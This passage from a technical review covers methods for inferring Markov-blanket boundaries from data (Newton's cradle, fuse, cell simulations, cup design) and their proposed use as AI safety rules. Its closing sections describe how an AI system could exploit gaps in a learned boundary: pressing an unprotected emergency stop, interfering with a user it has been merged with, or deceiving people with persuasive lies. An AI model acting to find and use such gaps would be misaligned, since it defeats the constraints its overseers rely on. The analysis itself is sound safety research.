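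Fitting the model means repeatedly estimating the labels from the summary variables, the summary variables from the labels, and then the coefficients from both. These updates are meant to raise the evidence lower bound, a score that increases with fit to the data and decreases with model complexity. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so Beck and Ramstead fitted the model at least ten times for each system and kept the version with the highest score.

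They tried four systems. These are the labels for the first three:

| System | Inside | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle (five hanging balls), most common solution | moving balls, on whichever side | balls at the moment of collision | stationary balls |
| Newton's cradle, second solution | moving balls on one side | stationary balls | moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | flame | front and back edges of the burning zone | burnt and unburnt fuse |
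| Lorenz system | state while circling one centre | state while crossing over | state while circling the other centre |

An earlier method, which looks for a fixed blanket based on the forces between the balls, found a single object centred on the middle ball of the cradle, regardless of how the balls were moving. Both of the dynamic program's solutions are closer to how people see the toy. But they differ in which balls form the boundary, and the more common one has no boundary most of the time.

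For the fuse, the program trained on 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 places and 800 moments. It followed each flame along the fuse and dropped the label when the flame went out. Its summary variables were less intuitive. The variable for the inside of the flame tracked the heat released and had little to do with the flame's position, which the environment's variable tracked. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but those runs scored lower.

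The fourth system was a simulation in which particles assemble into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the program used five: one for the initial disorder, two for the membrane (simple, then more complex) and two for the nucleus (loose, then tight). Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching between the two labels. A boundary that follows an agent's phases could be useful, but a rule that protects the simple membrane would stop applying once the membrane grew more complex.

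None of these systems makes decisions, so the results show that the program can find things but not that it can find agents. The main standard of success was agreement with human intuition. The notes for the code, *pyDMBD*, also list scripts for a flock of birds and an early simulation by Friston, but give no results for them.

### What replaces faithfulness and full observation

Beck and Ramstead's program doesn't test for independence, so it doesn't need a faithfulness assumption in the usual sense. It relies on parsimony instead. It also doesn't need a complete log, because it infers the summary variables. Relying on parsimony and inferring the variables both have drawbacks.

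The simplest description depends on which descriptions the model allows, and this model allows only linear changes in the summary variables. If an agent's next state is the exclusive-or of a sensor bit and a memory bit, both fair coins, the best linear prediction from those bits is no better than a guess, so the model would treat the agent's decision as noise. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that their program attributes nonlinear effects to noise, and give this as one reason not to rely on it for prediction. According to the notes for the code, a linear model is justified because some transformation of the measurements always makes the dynamics linear. But that transformation may need very many summary variables, and the same notes recommend using few because the fitting becomes slow.

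Hidden common causes are also a problem. The model treats the noise in s, b and z as independent, so if an unrecorded cause drives both the inside and the environment, the model has to route that cause's influence through b. The boundary then appears to carry a signal that never passes through it. The code has a setting for shared noise, but the notes advise against using it.

The zeros in A rule out direct influence between inside and environment, but a boundary variable may still be a collider that responds to both. Distinguishing sensors from actions would prevent this, but the model does not do so.

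Finally, the user chooses the maximum number of objects, the number of summary variables in each group, and the number of "roles", meaning the different ways one label can appear in the measurements. The fuse needed several roles because its burnt and unburnt parts look very different, although both count as environment. A physicist who knows the system can make these choices fairly easily, but someone searching an unfamiliar log for unfamiliar agents would have less information to base them on.

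### Later versions and proposals

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, extends the method for product designers. A designer states requirements, such as how hot the outside of a cup should be, and the program looks for a boundary that meets them and explains the data. Possati also defines a gap score, the difference in log-probability between the best and second-best partitions when there are no requirements. A gap near zero means that the data don't determine the boundary.

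The tests used simulated cups, each divided into 30 points. In one test, all the points had nearly the same readings, so the gap between the best partition and the runner-up was about zero. The program put six points in the boundary when given requirements for an espresso cup and three when given requirements for a travel mug, with the same results in all five runs. In another test, the gap was about 0.5 in natural logarithms, so the best partition was less than twice as probable as the runner-up. The same data gave a boundary of three or 21 points, depending on the requirements. Possati presents the tests, which use a much simpler scoring rule than the full model, as a check that the theory is consistent.

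The gap score would be useful in a search for agents because it would detect ties, such as the one between a sensor and its copy. It does not detect cases where the data clearly favor the wrong answer, as they did when two dependences between X and Y cancelled. The espresso cup shows another danger: when the data are ambiguous, added requirements about what an agent should be like may determine where the boundary falls.

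A working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), proposes choosing the level of detail first. The method groups a system's states in many ways and picks the grouping with the highest effective information, which is the mutual information between the present and next states when every present state is equally likely. It then learns a graph at that level and treats clusters with dense internal links and few external ones as agents. The draft argues that natural selection favours systems that control their own future, and that such systems have clean boundaries at the level where effective information peaks. It reports no tests. Calculating effective information requires knowing what follows from every state, including states that never occur in the log. A good regulator keeps its surroundings out of most states, so its log would lack much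 of this information.

### Telling an AI system what to leave alone

*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* describes a plan, discussed with the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), to locate the important boundaries in the world, chiefly those around people, and then protect them. It presents the plan as covering much of AI safety but not all of it.

If the program gets a person's boundary wrong, the rule based on it will be wrong too. If the boundary is missing, the rule gives the AI system no reason to leave the person alone. If it is too narrow, the rule doesn't cover some ways of affecting the person. If it is too wide, the rule forbids harmless actions or protects things that don't matter. If the program splits one person into two, the rule may count ordinary processes inside that person as violations.

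A merger can be worse than any of these. If the program treats two people as one agent, harm that one does to the other happens inside the boundary, so a rule against crossing boundaries doesn't apply to it. The rule also wouldn't apply to an AI system's interference with its user if the program merged the two. Zarncke's program merges agents that interact, and an assistant that works closely with one person all day interacts with that person more than almost anything else does.

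This table lists the likely errors by cause, with a check for each:

| Cause | Likely error | A check that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Boundary missing, or one agent split because its output goes with the outside disturbance | Block the agent's output and see whether the steady quantity starts to vary |
| Redundancy | Identical agents merged, or boundary too narrow because a copy replaces the real sensor | Search for all the boundaries, then give the copies different inputs |
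| Determinism | Boundary too narrow, because a record of the agent's state or its inputs hides the rest | Find variables that others determine exactly, remove each in turn and search again |
| Hidden common cause | Boundary too wide, or two agents merged | Record the suspected cause and see whether the boundary shrinks |
| Selection | Boundary too wide where selection links separate traits, too narrow where it removes variation | Repeat the search on a log that includes the cases that failed or left |
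| Small sample | Boundary too narrow, or one agent split because its internal links are weak | Add an artificial leak of known size to the data and see whether the program detects it |

The last check is the easiest because it needs no new data, while most of the others need a better log or an experiment. An analyst could copy the log, edit the copy so that the agent's next state depends slightly on an environment variable in a way that bypasses the sensors, and run the search again. If the program misses a planted leak of 0.05 bits, its failure to find real leaks of that size is not evidence that there are none.

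### Are approximate boundaries good enough?

Supporters of the plan do not expect exact boundaries. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* notes that people catch viruses from the air and that their brain activity disturbs the electric fields around them, so a strict standard would leave nobody with a boundary. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) treats blanket strength as a matter of degree that varies with location and the observer's scale. Zarncke also allows for inexact boundaries by setting a threshold, and adds that agents have to leak because otherwise they couldn't learn or communicate. This argument doesn't apply to Critch's measure, which doesn't count what comes in through a sensor as leakage.

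*«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggests average KL divergence as one error measure for a decision rule. It is the number of bits by which the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Infiltration is exactly the smallest average error that any such rule can reach. If the leak is 0.01 bits per step, the best such rule therefore falls short by only 0.01 bits per step, which is negligible for someone who wants to describe what an agent does.

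Wan and colleagues widened the true boundary of a target by adding the boundaries of its members. The wider sets predicted the target less well than the exact boundary but better than the full set of variables. A cautious designer could therefore widen a learned boundary in the same way. If a search for the thermostat switch's boundary found the heater but missed the override button, widening would restore the button, because it belongs to the heater's boundary.

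According to *Boundaries and AI safety compilation*, Dalrymple's rule only has to make existential safety highly probable, so it doesn't need to contain much ethics. For instance, it would not commit an AI system to curing cancer, since cancer happens inside a person's blanket. To avoid killing everyone, an AI system probably doesn't need to know where each person ends to the nearest millimetre. Zarncke adds that people are already good at finding agents in complicated scenes, so a program should be able to learn to do it.

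One argument against this approach is that a small average leak of information can hide a large, rare one. The emergency stop button provides at most 0.004 bits per step because people hardly ever press it, but pressing it stops the machine. Taking the maximum over time instead of the average wouldn't reveal the button's influence if a press is equally unlikely at every step, because the figure for each step is already an average over everything that might happen at that step.

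The threshold rests on frequencies logged when nobody was looking for a way around the boundary, and an AI system that pursues a goal also changes those frequencies. Suppose the learned boundary leaves out the emergency stop, and stopping the machine would help the AI system. A rule that protects only the learned boundary steers the system towards the stop, because the rule blocks every route through that boundary. If the system pressed the button half the time, the leak could rise from 0.004 bits to a full bit.

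The results on prediction are less reassuring than they first appear, because Wan and colleagues widened the true boundary, which a program working from real data doesn't have. In their analysis of TabPFN, a set of variables had to include roughly 80% of the true boundary before it was likely to do better than the full list. Neither local search method reached that level on average at any size. They also found that keeping only a target's direct causes and effects did much worse than keeping the full boundary, which includes the other causes of those effects. For an agent, those other causes include whatever else can act on the things it controls, such as the override button.

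Better boundaries would also not prevent harms such as a persuasive lie, which crosses no boundary in Critch's sense. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argues that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses helps little, because a superintelligent attacker could do enough damage that way.

The two sides are partly talking about different uses. An approximate boundary is probably good enough for finding candidate agents in a large log for a person to examine, where the worst result is wasted time or a missed candidate. It is much weaker as the only limit on what a capable AI system may touch, because the system will tend to find the gaps as it searches for options. The threshold ε would then have to reflect what could pass through a gap if someone tried to use it, which can't be learned from a log.

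An experiment could reveal what recorded data does not. Kenton and colleagues identify agents by changing how their actions affect the world, and several checks in the table work similarly. Such experiments are harmless on a thermostat or a simulated agent, but testing whether an unguarded route affects people means using it on them, which the rule was supposed to prevent.
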